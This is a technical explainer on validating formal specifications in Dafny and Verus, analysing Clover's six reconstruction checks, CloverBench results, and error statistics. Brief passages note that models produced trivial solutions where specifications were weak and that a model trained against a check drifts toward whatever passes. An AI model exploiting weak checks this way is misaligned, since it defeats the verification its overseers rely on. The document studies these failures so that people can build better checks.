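# Checking formal specifications against docstrings and code, with reconstruction tests and language-model critics

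## What a verifier proves and what it leaves unchecked

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise description of its behaviour, called a *specification*. A *verifier* is a program that carries out the proof. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. A successful proof covers every input that the specification permits, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried.

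Formal verification stayed rare for decades because it took far more labour than programming, but language models have changed that. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) tested nine general-purpose models by giving them finished specifications and asking for code with a proof. For 82% of the Dafny tasks and 44% of the Verus tasks, at least one model succeeded. A model can also write the specification, but someone then has to check whether it matches what the user wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls this check the central bottleneck, because only the user can say for certain that a specification is right.

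Researchers have tried two substitutes for asking the user, both meant to check something that the verifier's proof leaves out. A *reconstruction check*, as in the system Clover, has a language model rebuild one artifact from another and tests whether the result is equivalent to the original. A *critic*, as in AlphaVerus, uses a language model to accept or reject a specification.

### One method and its parts

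The *requirement* is the natural-language statement of what the user wants the program to do. Suppose a user wants the largest number in a non-empty array. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) works through a Dafny method for this task, and the version below differs from it only in small details.

```dafny
// Returns the largest value in the non-empty array a.
method MaxArray(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
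  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] <= m
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < n && a[j] == m
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The comment at the top is the *docstring*, the natural-language description attached to the function. It may be copied from the user's requirement, or a model may have written it, in which case it too could be wrong. The `requires` and `ensures` lines form the specification, which Sun and colleagues call the annotations. The assignments, the loop and the comparison are the code. The `invariant` lines belong to the proof. They have no effect when the program runs, but Dafny needs them to reason about the loop.

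The `requires` line is a *precondition*, a condition that must hold before the method starts. Here the caller has to supply at least one element. Without that line, Dafny rejects the method because `a[0]` might not exist.

The `ensures` lines are *postconditions*, which must hold when the method returns. The first requires that no element exceed `m`. On its own, it would allow any large enough number, such as the sum of the elements' absolute values. The second requires that `m` occur in the array, and on its own it would allow a program that always returns the first element. Together they allow only one answer, and Dafny can prove this. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a copy of one of Dafny's own test files, contains a short lemma showing that any two numbers satisfying both conditions are equal.

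A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the first pass through a loop and remains true after each pass. The second and third invariants above are the two postconditions restricted to the first `n` elements. When the loop ends, `n` equals the length of the array, so these invariants are the full postconditions. The argument is a proof by induction on the number of passes.

### What the proof covers

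Dafny translates the code and its annotations into logical formulas and hands them to an automated solver. Write P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and p(x) for the program's output on input x. If the solver proves all the formulas, then

$$\text{for every input } x, \text{ if } P(x) \text{ holds, then } Q(x, p(x)) \text{ holds.}$$

Dafny also proves that the program terminates and that it never has a run-time error such as an index outside the array. When a proof fails, the code may violate its specification, or the solver may have missed a proof that exists.

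That formula does not include the requirement. If we changed the docstring above to "Returns the smallest value", Dafny would still accept the method, because comments play no part in the proof. According to the official Dafny tutorial, the proof shows that the code matches the annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

Real datasets contain programs where the condition fails. MBPP-DFY-50 is a set of 50 Dafny programs translated by hand from Python. One of them, `IsSublist`, should report whether one sequence occurs inside another. Its postcondition has the form `true <== (exists ...)`, which means "if the sequence occurs, then true" and therefore holds whatever the method returns. The body searches for the sequence but sets the result to false on its last line, so the method always returns false, and Dafny still verifies it. Sun and colleagues list it among the faulty programs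 that Clover found in the dataset.

The same dataset has a subtler case in a method that tests whether n is a perfect square. When the answer is "no", the postcondition requires only that no square *smaller than* n be equal to n, which is always true. The code is correct, but a program that always answers "no" would also satisfy the specification.

### Sorting, one clause at a time

For the requirement "sort this list of integers into increasing order, keeping repeated values", an obvious first specification is "the output is in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification only constrains pairs of positions in the output, and an empty list has no pairs, so the specification is vacuously true. An empty list also satisfies any other postcondition that only restricts the elements present in the output.

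The signature below adds clauses that close it by degrees.

```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]  // order
  ensures |r| == |s|                                        // length
  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> x in s                    // set of values
  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)                        // number of each
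```

For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3]. Adding the length clause to the order clause rules out the empty list, but a program can still return three zeros. The set clause rules out the zeros by requiring the output to have the same distinct values as the input. It still allows [1, 1, 3], which a program could produce by sorting the distinct values and filling the remaining places with copies of the smallest one.

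That last fault is easy to miss because the order, length and set clauses already force the right answer on a list without repeats, so trying the specification on [5, 2, 9] doesn't reveal it. The final clause compares multisets, which record how many times each value occurs, and it leaves only [1, 3, 3]. It also implies the length and set clauses, so the specification needs only the order and multiset clauses.

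The empty-list trick also occurs outside textbook examples. Bursuc and colleagues found a handful of specifications in their benchmark that admitted trivial solutions, and on the Dafny tasks the models gave trivial solutions where the specification was weak. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the common elements of two arrays. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it required only that every element of the result occur in both arrays and that none repeat, so the empty list again passed. The fix was to change a one-way implication to a two-way one, so that every common element must also appear in the result.

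How common this is depends on where the specifications come from. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful solutions for each language and data source in their benchmark. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The sample is small, and it leaves out every task the models failed to solve.

### Too weak, too strong and faithful

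A specification is *weak*, or too weak, if a program that violates the requirement can satisfy it. It is *trivial* if a program that does no real work can satisfy it, such as one that returns zero or an empty list. For sorting, the order clause is trivial on its own and remains trivial with the length clause. Adding the set clause makes the specification weak but no longer trivial, because a program has to do most of the work of sorting to satisfy it. A check that searches for trivial programs would therefore expose the first two versions but could easily pass the third.

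A specification is *too strong* if it rules out a program that meets the requirement. Suppose the user wants the position of any largest element, but the specification requires the first such position. A program that returns the last is correct, but the verifier will reject it. A *faithful* specification allows exactly the behaviour that the requirement allows.

Whether a specification is faithful depends on the requirement. The full sorting specification is faithful to "sort, keeping repeats", but it is both too weak and too strong for "sort and remove duplicates". For the input [3, 1, 3], it is too weak because it accepts the wrong answer [1, 3, 3], and too strong because it rejects the right answer [1, 3].

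A successful proof does not show whether a postcondition is correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports an example in which Claude Opus 4.5, over several attempts at the same method, wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one too strong and one correct. The method body verified every time, and only test cases with known answers exposed the faulty versions.

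Loosening a precondition makes the specification as a whole *more* demanding. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates errors in both directions with binary search, which looks up a value in a sorted array. One faulty precondition requires strictly increasing values. This excludes valid arrays with repeated values, on which a program may then do anything, so the specification is too weak. Another faulty precondition omits the requirement that the array be sorted. A correct binary search would fail to verify against it, so the specification is too strong.

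An exercise in the Dafny tutorial is an extreme case of the first error. The student must find a precondition under which `y := x + 2` verifies as computing the absolute value of x. The answer is to permit only x = −1.

The standard words for the two kinds of fault are "unsound" and "incomplete", but authors disagree about which is which. Sun and colleagues call a specification complete when it is strong enough for a model to rebuild the code from it, and they use soundness to mean that the code satisfies the specification. Lahiri and *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, use the words the same way. Agarwal and colleagues reverse them, calling a specification sound if it accepts no wrong output and complete if it rejects no right output. *VerusEval* (2026), a later evaluation of model-written Verus specifications, uses their definitions. *Spec-Harness* (2026) keeps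 "completeness" but replaces "soundness" with "correctness". *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verifiable code generation, swaps the words between preconditions and postconditions, so a precondition that accepts invalid inputs is "incomplete" but a postcondition that accepts wrong outputs is "unsound".

| Work | Word for a postcondition that accepts no wrong output | Word for a postcondition that rejects no right output |
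|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | complete | sound |
| Lahiri | complete | sound |
| *SpecRL* | complete | sound |
| *Spec-Harness* | complete | correct |
| Agarwal and colleagues | sound | complete |
| *VerusEval* | sound | complete |
| *VERINA* | sound | complete |

The standards of comparison also differ: Agarwal and colleagues measure a specification against the informal problem statement, while *SpecRL* measures it against the program and states that this cannot recover an intention missing from the code. A specification can therefore be sound and complete in *SpecRL*'s sense while precisely describing a program that does the wrong thing. From here on, "too weak" and "too strong" describe the specification as a whole, relative to the requirement.

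### Three uses of a check

A check on specifications can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* passes an unfaithful specification, and a *false rejection* rejects a faithful one. The harm each error does depends on how the verdict is used.

The simplest use of the check is to filter finished output. Sun and colleagues propose using Clover this way. A model generates code, a specification and a docstring, and Clover accepts or rejects the result. A false acceptance lets a bad program through. A false rejection discards a good program, but the user can often get another by asking the model to try again.

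A check can also select outputs for a *self-improving pipeline*, a system that reuses its accepted outputs as examples or training data in later rounds. AlphaVerus is one such system. Lahiri describes another, for Rust programs in Verus, which filtered model-written specifications and proofs and reached 3.6 times the proof accuracy of GPT-4o given no examples. A false acceptance does more harm in these systems because the weak specification becomes a model for later ones.

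The third use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, as in *SpecRL*. The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each output it might write for a given prompt. The *reward* is a number that a scoring procedure gives each output. Training makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely, even when the score does not match what the designer intended.

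A check's error rate as a filter does not carry over to its use in training, because that rate was measured on specifications from a model that never trained against the check. A policy trained on the check's results shifts towards whatever passes. If some kind of weak specification passes and is easier to write than a faithful one, training will tend to produce more of it.

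## Running the six reconstruction checks

Clover accepts a program only if its docstring, specification and code all agree. It checks each of the three pairs in both directions, which makes six checks. One is Dafny's ordinary proof. The other five are reconstruction checks, for which Sun and colleagues used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

The comparisons only make sense if each artifact determines a single output for every permitted input. The task "Return the position of any largest element" is out of scope because two correct programs can return different positions, and Clover would treat them as inconsistent. Clover also counts everything in the method body as code, including the loop invariants.

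### The checks on the maximum of an array

| Check | Clover's name | What GPT-4 sees | What GPT-4 writes | Test of equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code against specification | anno-sound | (no model) | (nothing) | Dafny's proof |
| Specification to code | anno-complete | signature and specification | method body | same outputs on five inputs |
| Docstring to specification | doc2anno | signature and docstring | specification | Dafny lemma |
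| Specification to docstring | anno2doc | signature and specification | three docstrings | GPT-4's verdict |
| Code to docstring | code2doc | code, with preconditions as assertions | three docstrings | GPT-4's verdict |
| Docstring to code | doc2code | signature and docstring | method body | same outputs on five inputs |

For the specification-to-code check on the array maximum, Clover gives GPT-4 the `requires` and `ensures` lines under a method header renamed `foo`. Without the renaming, GPT-4 could infer what to write from a name like `maxArray`, even if the specification were inadequate. GPT-4 wrote a correct loop on its first try.

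Clover then runs the original and the rebuilt code on five inputs that come with the benchmark. For this method they are [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], [−1, −2, −3, −4, −5], [0, 0, 0], [5, 10] and [99]. The largest value is always at one end of the array, so a program that returned the larger of the first and last elements would pass all five tests, but it would wrongly return 2 for [1, 3, 2]. Anyone building such a check today would want more inputs, or a proof that the two programs are equivalent.

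The docstring-to-code check uses the same five inputs. GPT-4 receives the docstring "Returns the maximum value m present in the array a" and writes a body without any specification. If the body fails to compile, GPT-4 receives the compiler's error messages but not the verifier's, so that only the docstring describes what the code should do.

For the docstring-to-specification check, the prompt asks for the weakest preconditions and strongest postconditions that fit the docstring. Clover first compiles GPT-4's answer with an empty method body to find syntax errors. It then puts the original and rebuilt specifications into a template and asks Dafny to prove them equivalent. For the array maximum, the template looks like this, with names changed for readability:

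```dafny
predicate PreOriginal(a: array<int>) { a.Length >= 1 }
predicate PreRebuilt(a: array<int>)  { a.Length > 0 }

lemma PreEq(a: array<int>)
  ensures PreOriginal(a) <==> PreRebuilt(a)
{}

predicate PostOriginal(a: array<int>, m: int)
  reads a
{
  (forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> m >= a[j]) &&
  (exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && m == a[j])
}

predicate PostRebuilt(a: array<int>, m: int)
  reads a
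{
  (forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m) &&
  (exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m)
}

lemma PostEq(a: array<int>, m: int)
  requires PreOriginal(a) && PreRebuilt(a)
  ensures PostOriginal(a, m) <==> PostRebuilt(a, m)
{}
```

The empty braces after each lemma mean that Dafny has to find the proof without hints, which it does here. If the original specification lacked its `exists` line, `PostEq` would be false, because the array [1] and m = 2 would satisfy the original postcondition but not the rebuilt one.

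When Dafny proves both lemmas, the specifications are equivalent. A failed proof is weaker evidence that they differ. For a benchmark program that tests whether a value occurs exactly once in an array, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition equivalent to the original, but Dafny couldn't prove it. Clover counts that as a mismatch.

The two checks that produce docstrings use a language model for both generation and comparison. GPT-4 writes three descriptions of the specification or the code. In a separate call with no memory of the first, it answers yes or no to whether a new docstring and the original describe exactly the same behaviour. The check passes if at least one of the three gets a "yes". When the source is code, Clover copies the preconditions into the body as `assert` statements, because a loop over an array doesn't show whether the caller may pass an empty one. The code in the paper's example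 also keeps its loop invariants, which for the array maximum nearly restate the postcondition, so GPT-4 has more information than the bare program would give it.

### Repair tries and repeated runs

Clover gives the model second chances at two levels. In outline, the procedure is:

```
accept(docstring, specification, code):
    if Dafny cannot verify code against specification: return false
    for each of the five reconstruction checks:
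        run the check up to k times, stopping at the first success
        if no run succeeded: return false
    return true
```

Within one run, GPT-4 gets up to three tries to write code or a specification that compiles, with the error messages from each failed try. Sun and colleagues found this feedback important because GPT-4 knew Dafny's syntax poorly. It almost always left out the `reads` clause on its first try, for example, and it kept adding a null check that current versions of Dafny no longer need. A rebuilt program that compiles but gives the wrong output gets no further try in that run. (The paper is unclear on one detail. Its pseudocode stops as soon as the rebuilt code compiles, while its text implies that the specification-to-code check also sends back the verifier's errors.)

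The number *k* controls how often Clover repeats a whole check, and one success in *k* runs is enough to pass it. If a single run passes with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{the check passes}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Repeating a check reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. A correct program that passes half the time at k = 1 will pass 99.9% of the time at k = 10, but a faulty program that passes a check one time in ten at k = 1 will pass it about 65% of the time at k = 10. Clover guards against false acceptances by requiring a program to pass all six checks.

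The repetition also requires more model calls. One run of the five reconstruction checks can use up to 21 model responses: nine attempts at code or specifications, six docstrings and six verdicts. At k = 10, the limit is 210 responses per program.

### CloverBench

Sun and colleagues wrote their own test set, CloverBench, because existing Dafny datasets often had imprecise docstrings or more than one method per program. It has 60 small programs of the kind found in introductory textbooks, such as binary search and selection sort. Each comes with four incorrect variants:

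- The docstring is stronger or weaker than it should be, and the specification and code are correct.
- The specification is too weak, and the docstring and code are correct.
- The docstring and the specification are both too weak, in the same way, and the code is correct.
- The specification and code agree with each other but not with the docstring.

All 240 variants pass Dafny's proof, so a check that used only the verifier would accept them all. Sun and colleagues left out variants with faulty code and an unchanged specification, since Dafny already rejects those. They also left out variants with changes to all three artifacts because they reasoned that these would be either nonsense or a correct version of some other program. The project's web page describes an earlier version of the dataset with three incorrect variants per program. The current release has grown to 62 programs, which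 *claimcheck* (2026) reuses to test a different kind of check.

Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) at k = 1 and 52 (87%) at k = 10. It accepted none of the incorrect variants at either setting.

The next table shows how many of the 60 programs each check rejected at k = 1 and at k = 10.

| Check | Correct programs | Docstring wrong | Specification weakened | Docstring and specification weakened | Specification and code wrong |
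|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny's proof | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Specification to code | 7 / 3 | 7 / 3 | 26 / 16 | 26 / 21 | 33 / 27 |
| Docstring to specification | 9 / 7 | 57 / 54 | 60 / 60 | 44 / 30 | 60 / 60 |
| Specification to docstring | 0 / 0 | 42 / 34 | 24 / 13 | 24 / 4 | 42 / 27 |
| Code to docstring | 2 / 0 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 | 51 / 43 | 43 / 40 |
| Docstring to code | 11 / 4 | 39 / 37 | 11 / 4 | 31 / 18 | 58 / 55 |
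| Any of the six | 15 / 8 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |

Sun and colleagues print "60%" beside the count 24/60 in two cells of the specification-to-docstring row. The percentage should be 40%, because the program-by-program results in the appendix confirm the count.

Programs that are hard for GPT-4 tend to fail several checks at once, so the checks don't fail independently. If they did, the acceptance rates for correct programs at k = 1 would multiply to about 59%, well below the 75% that Sun and colleagues observed. Multiplying the error rates of the separate checks therefore won't give the combined error rate, so Sun and colleagues limit their reconstruction theorem to a single check.

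### How Clover catches a weak specification

The third column of results matters most here, because a weak specification with correct code is exactly the fault that a verifier misses.

Two of the six checks can do little to detect variants in which only the specification is weak, because the code and the docstring still match. The code-to-docstring check rejected none of these variants. The docstring-to-code check rejected 11 at k = 1 and 4 at k = 10, the same numbers as for the correct programs, so those rejections came from GPT-4's trouble writing Dafny.

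Sun and colleagues included the specification-to-code check to stop specifications that are too trivial. It rejected 26 of the 60 weakened specifications at k = 1 and 16 at k = 10. Even these counts overstate how well it detected the weakening, because it had also rejected the correct specification for seven of the 26 programs at k = 1 and three of the 16 at k = 10. The weakening seems to have caused the rejection for the remaining 19 and 13 programs.

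The likely reason is that GPT-4 fills the gaps in a weak specification with the usual program. A model that reads "the output is in increasing order" will probably write a sorting routine, even though returning an empty list would satisfy the specification. The rebuilt code then matches the original on all five inputs, and the check passes. CloverBench has two sorting programs, bubble sort and selection sort, and the weakened specifications of both passed this check at k = 1 and k = 10. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could sometimes write the correct code from an incomplete docstring or specification, often because the signature revealed the task. So the check measures whether a model can guess the intended program from the specification, which it can often do even when the specification is weak.

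The specification-to-docstring check did slightly worse, with 24 rejections at k = 1 and 13 at k = 10. The problem is the comparison step, where GPT-4 usually noticed when two docstrings contradicted each other but often missed a detail that one of them left out. A weak specification leads to this kind of omission.

The docstring-to-specification check rejected all 60 weakened specifications. GPT-4 writes the new specification without seeing the weak one, so to produce a match it would have to leave out the same condition by chance. Dafny then compares the two logically, so it catches a missing condition that a model might overlook when comparing two English sentences. Without this check, Clover would have accepted 19 of the 60 at k = 1 and 35 at k = 10.

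That check is also the main source of false rejections. Clover rejected eight correct programs at k = 10. Seven of them failed the docstring-to-specification check, and four of those seven failed no other check. For those seven programs, the check rejected both the correct specification and the weakened one, so it distinguished the two for 53 programs rather than 60.

Its strength depends on a correct docstring. When Sun and colleagues weakened the docstring along with the specification, its rejections fell to 44 at k = 1 and 30 at k = 10, because GPT-4 could no longer find the missing condition in the docstring. But the code was still correct, and the code-to-docstring check caught many of the rest. At k = 10, sixteen of these variants failed only that check, so their rejection depended entirely on GPT-4's comparison of two docstrings, which Sun and colleagues describe as "not very strong".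 This matters whenever a model writes both the docstring and the specification.

### How much zero out of 60 can show

Zero acceptances among 60 weakened specifications doesn't mean that the true rate of false acceptance is zero. If Clover accepted a fraction *q* of such specifications in the long run, the chance of seeing none in an independent sample of 60 would be

$$(1-q)^{60}.$$

For q = 1% this is 55%, so a check that accepts 1% of weak specifications would still get a perfect score more often than not. For q = 5% it is 4.6%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives q = 4.9%, the usual 95% upper limit. The result on CloverBench is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

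The 240 incorrect variants are four alterations of each of 60 programs, so they aren't independent, and they mix faults that Clover catches in different ways. Pooling them would lower the limit to about 1.2%, but we could infer little about weak specifications in particular from that figure.

The 5% limit also holds only if the test cases resemble the faults Clover would encounter in use. Sun and colleagues wrote the test cases by hand from textbook programs. They point out that they chose faults that pass Dafny's proof, which makes their set harder than a natural mix of errors. But the programs are short and similar ones were probably in GPT-4's training data, so its reconstructions were likely better than on unfamiliar code. The calculation can't correct for either effect.

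### Trials outside the main benchmark

Sun and colleagues also ran Clover on MBPP-DFY-50, whose faults nobody had planted. Seventeen of its 50 programs were out of scope because fifteen used helper functions or predicates, which Clover couldn't handle, and two had docstrings that allowed more than one output. Clover accepted 24 of the other 33 programs, and inspection found all 24 correct. Of the nine it rejected, six were wrong and three were correct. The docstring-to-specification check caused all three false rejections. Clover therefore accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs, or 89%.

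The paper's text describes five of the six faults as contradictions between the docstring and the precondition, and one as a weak postcondition. Its appendix instead shows two weak postconditions, in `IsSublist` and the perfect-square test from the previous section. The other four specifications are also too weak, because their preconditions are narrower than their docstrings. For example, one method should reverse the first k elements of an array for any k from 0 upwards, but its specification requires k to be at least 2.

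This trial is good evidence that Clover can find real mistakes in a published dataset, but much weaker evidence about how many mistakes it misses. Clover accepted none of the six faulty programs, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate for faulty programs of up to 39%. It also couldn't handle about a third of the dataset's simple programs, and it would exclude far more of an ordinary codebase, where helper functions are common.

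In a smaller trial, Sun and colleagues wrote 41 correct Verus programs and began each prompt with a few examples of Verus syntax, which was then very new. Clover accepted 32 programs at k = 1 and 36 at k = 10. The five it still rejected all failed the docstring-to-specification check. The trial included no incorrect programs, so it measured only false rejections.

The last trial is closest to how someone would use Clover. For each of the 60 programs, GPT-4 received only the docstring and a signature, and made 20 independent attempts to write both the specification and the code. It succeeded on the first attempt for 24 programs and at least once for 41. Clover, which is meant to find the correct attempts without a human reading them all, accepted at least one for 39 of those 41 programs. Across all attempts, it accepted 490 of the 548 correct ones and none of the 652 wrong ones.

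False rejections cost Clover only two programs, each with a single correct attempt among its 20.

Zero out of 652 is weaker evidence than it looks beside zero out of 60, for two reasons. More than half of the wrong attempts (380) came from 19 programs that GPT-4 never got right, and attempts at the same program probably share mistakes. Also, only wrong attempts that Dafny verified test the reconstruction checks, and the published results don't separate these from the ones Dafny alone would have rejected.

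### Later models and later versions of the idea

These results are for GPT-4 and a 2023 version of Dafny. They depended heavily on the choice of model. With CodeLlama-34b, an open-weight model from Meta, Clover accepted only two of the 60 correct programs. Later researchers have used the benchmark and parts of the method, but there seems to be no published rerun of all six checks with a current model.

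Newer models can write valid Dafny reliably, so the syntax errors behind many of the false rejections should have largely disappeared. *DafnyPro* (2026), which adds the invariants and assertions needed for a proof, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to complete every Clover program it was tested on. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs by writing specifications and proof annotations, needing two attempts on average. Neither result comes from rerunning Clover itself.

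Proving two specifications equivalent may remain a bottleneck. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on problems in the proof language Lean. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems. A formal comparison with the reference specifications accepted Claude's specifications for 81.3% of the problems whose references were correct. The percentages have different bases, so their difference isn't an exact error rate, but it suggests that a modern version of the docstring-to-specification check would still reject some good specifications.

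*VerusEval* found a similar gap in Verus, using 13,716 model-written programs with specifications. Among the verified programs that passed tests on sample inputs and outputs, Verus could prove only 63.2% of the specifications equivalent to their references. Some of the rest differ from their references, and others are equivalent but Verus couldn't prove it. *VerusEval* therefore records each proof attempt as proved, rejected or unresolved (for instance, because of a timeout), which is more informative than Clover's yes or no. It also compares postconditions on all inputs, whereas Clover's lemma compares them only where both preconditions hold. Clover's comparison is better for an accept-or-reject check, since a difference on forbidden inputs does no harm.

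Two projects have applied the consistency idea in other settings. *CASCADE* (2026) drops the formal specification and looks for mismatches between documentation and code in real software. It has a model write unit tests and an alternative implementation from the documentation, then combines them to reduce false alarms. On a dataset of real inconsistencies, 88% of its reports were correct. It also found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies in widely used open-source projects, and the maintainers fixed ten. *BRIDGE* (2025) instead adds artifacts, requiring code, specification, theorem and proof in Lean to stay consistent. Its main experiments measure how well models generate these artifacts, so they give no acceptance rates to compare with Clover's.

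A better model would probably reduce Clover's false rejections, but its effect on false acceptances is harder to predict. The model should compare docstrings more carefully, which would help the two checks that rely on GPT-4's verdict. But it should also be better at guessing the intended program from a weak specification, which would make the specification-to-code check pass more often when it should fail. When k rose from 1 to 10, GPT-4 had more chances to guess well, and the number of weakened specifications that this check caught fell from 26 to 16.

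## When the three artifacts agree and are still wrong

A reconstruction check compares artifacts with one another, not with what the user intended. If the docstring, specification and code share a mistake, all six of Clover's checks can pass. Sun and colleagues analyse a single check in an appendix, and their assumptions show where this can happen.

### A probability model of one check

A reconstruction check starts from one artifact, x, and compares the reconstruction with another, y. In the docstring-to-specification check, x is the docstring and y is the original specification. The analysis sorts all possible specifications into classes by logical equivalence. It assumes that x and y are either truly consistent or not, and that x is consistent with at most one class.

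The language model acts as a *transfer model*, which means that, given x, it writes each possible output with some fixed probability. The chance that one run produces a member of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in that class. One class, the *preferred* class, must be more likely than any other. The check draws one output and accepts if the output is equivalent to y.

The argument depends mostly on two further assumptions. *Alignment* means that the preferred class is nearly always the one truly consistent with x. *Concentration* means that the preferred class is reasonably likely and every other class is very unlikely.

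| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed size |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | Among consistent pairs, the fraction in which y is in the preferred class | close to 1 |
| $c_0$ | Among inconsistent pairs, the fraction in which y is in the preferred class anyway | close to 0 |
| $l$ | Lower limit on the probability of the preferred class, for consistent pairs with y in that class | substantial, such as 0.3 |
| $u$ | Upper limit on the probability of any other class, for inconsistent pairs with y outside the preferred class | negligible |
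| $p_c$ | Probability that the limit *l* or *u* holds for such a pair | close to 1 |

Let A be the probability that the check accepts a consistent pair, and R the probability that it accepts an inconsistent one. If the equivalence test makes no errors, then

$$A \ge l \, p_c \, c_1$$

$$R \le c_0 + (1-c_0)(1-p_c) + (1-c_0)\,p_c\,u.$$

The three terms of the second bound correspond to three ways a false acceptance can happen. The model may tend to produce the wrong answer that y contains ($c_0$). Its outputs may not be concentrated, in which case the bound allows for acceptance with probability 1. Finally, even if the assumptions hold, the model may produce an answer in the wrong class by chance, with probability at most *u*.

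Suppose $c_1 = p_c = 0.95$, $l = 0.3$ and $c_0 = u = 0.02$. Then A is at least 0.27 and R is at most 0.088. More than half of that 0.088 comes from pairs where concentration fails.

Clover doesn't closely meet these assumptions. Sun and colleagues concede that *u* may not be negligible, and their equivalence test for docstrings is far from perfect. For the specification-to-docstring check on weakened specifications, they estimate R as 0.4, but that estimate uses the misprinted percentage mentioned earlier, and the counts give 0.6. A single check with that error rate is a poor filter, so Clover's perfect record on faulty programs comes from combining the checks, which the theorem doesn't cover.

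### One correct output for every input

The assumption that x is consistent with at most one class is the reason for Clover's single-output condition. For a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q, the condition is that

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } P(x), \text{ exactly one } y \text{ satisfies } Q(x, y).$$

The condition excludes any task with several acceptable answers, such as finding a shortest route when two routes tie, ordering jobs so that each comes after the jobs it depends on, or computing a square root to within some tolerance. Adding a tie-breaking rule can make some of these tasks meet the condition, but the specification is then stricter than what the user asked for.

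A weak postcondition usually violates the condition too, because several programs with different outputs can satisfy it. So the theorem gives no guarantee for the specification-to-code check on weak specifications, which are the fault this check was meant to find. Sun and colleagues leave the corresponding entries blank in their table of estimates because the assumptions fail there.

The condition also suggests a test that Clover doesn't include. If a specification allows two outputs for the same input, it is either too weak or out of scope, and Dafny can check for this without a language model. The lemma in *maximum.dfy* that proves the array maximum unique is an example of such a check. Several postconditions in MBPP-DFY-50, such as the one for `IsSublist`, would fail it because they allow both "yes" and "no" for the same input. The test wouldn't catch a precondition that is too narrow,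 or a specification that precisely describes the wrong function. Dafny would probably need help proving that the output is unique for something like sorting.

### What retries do

Suppose a correct reconstruction appears with probability 0.3 per run, and a match with a faulty original appears with probability 0.02. If ten runs are independent and one match is enough, then

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

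Sun and colleagues recommend repeating the check because repetition widens the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty programs. Here, going from one run to ten widens that gap from 28 to 79 percentage points. But it also raises the share of accepted programs that are faulty, which matters to anyone relying on the check. If half of the candidates are faulty, that share rises from 6% to 16%.

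Requiring at least two matches in ten runs would be a better rule, with the same maximum number of runs. It would accept 85% of the correct originals and 1.6% of the faulty ones, and both rates are better than those for a single run. Clover can't apply this rule because it stops at the first match.

Neither rule helps if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer *self-consistent* if 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's default answer. If the original contains such an error, the first ten reconstructions will probably all match it.

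### Why the six acceptance rates don't multiply

Clover accepted 0.75 of the correct programs in CloverBench at k = 1, while multiplying the acceptance rates of the separate checks gives 0.59. The actual rate is higher because easy programs tend to pass every check. If two checks reject the same 20% of programs, together they accept 80%, not the 64% that multiplication gives.

Multiplying the checks' separate acceptance rates can also overestimate how often a program passes all of them. When Sun and colleagues weakened the docstring and the specification together, the separate rates at k = 10 multiplied to 6%, or between three and four programs out of 60, but Clover accepted none. Independent checks would accept none only about one time in forty, so each check may have been more likely to reject the programs that the others accepted.

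That result does not justify multiplying small error rates together for a new set of programs. The same language model performs all five reconstructions, so a single misunderstanding can go undetected in several of them.

### How often models repeat an error

Research on *N-version programming* offers a way to measure this. Separate teams write the same program, and a majority vote decides each output, which works best if the teams make different mistakes. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, each written by different people, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

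Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs and a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

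The task required the smallest circle that encloses three points. The most common mistake, which many programs made, was to compute the circle through all three points, which is larger when the triangle is obtuse. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

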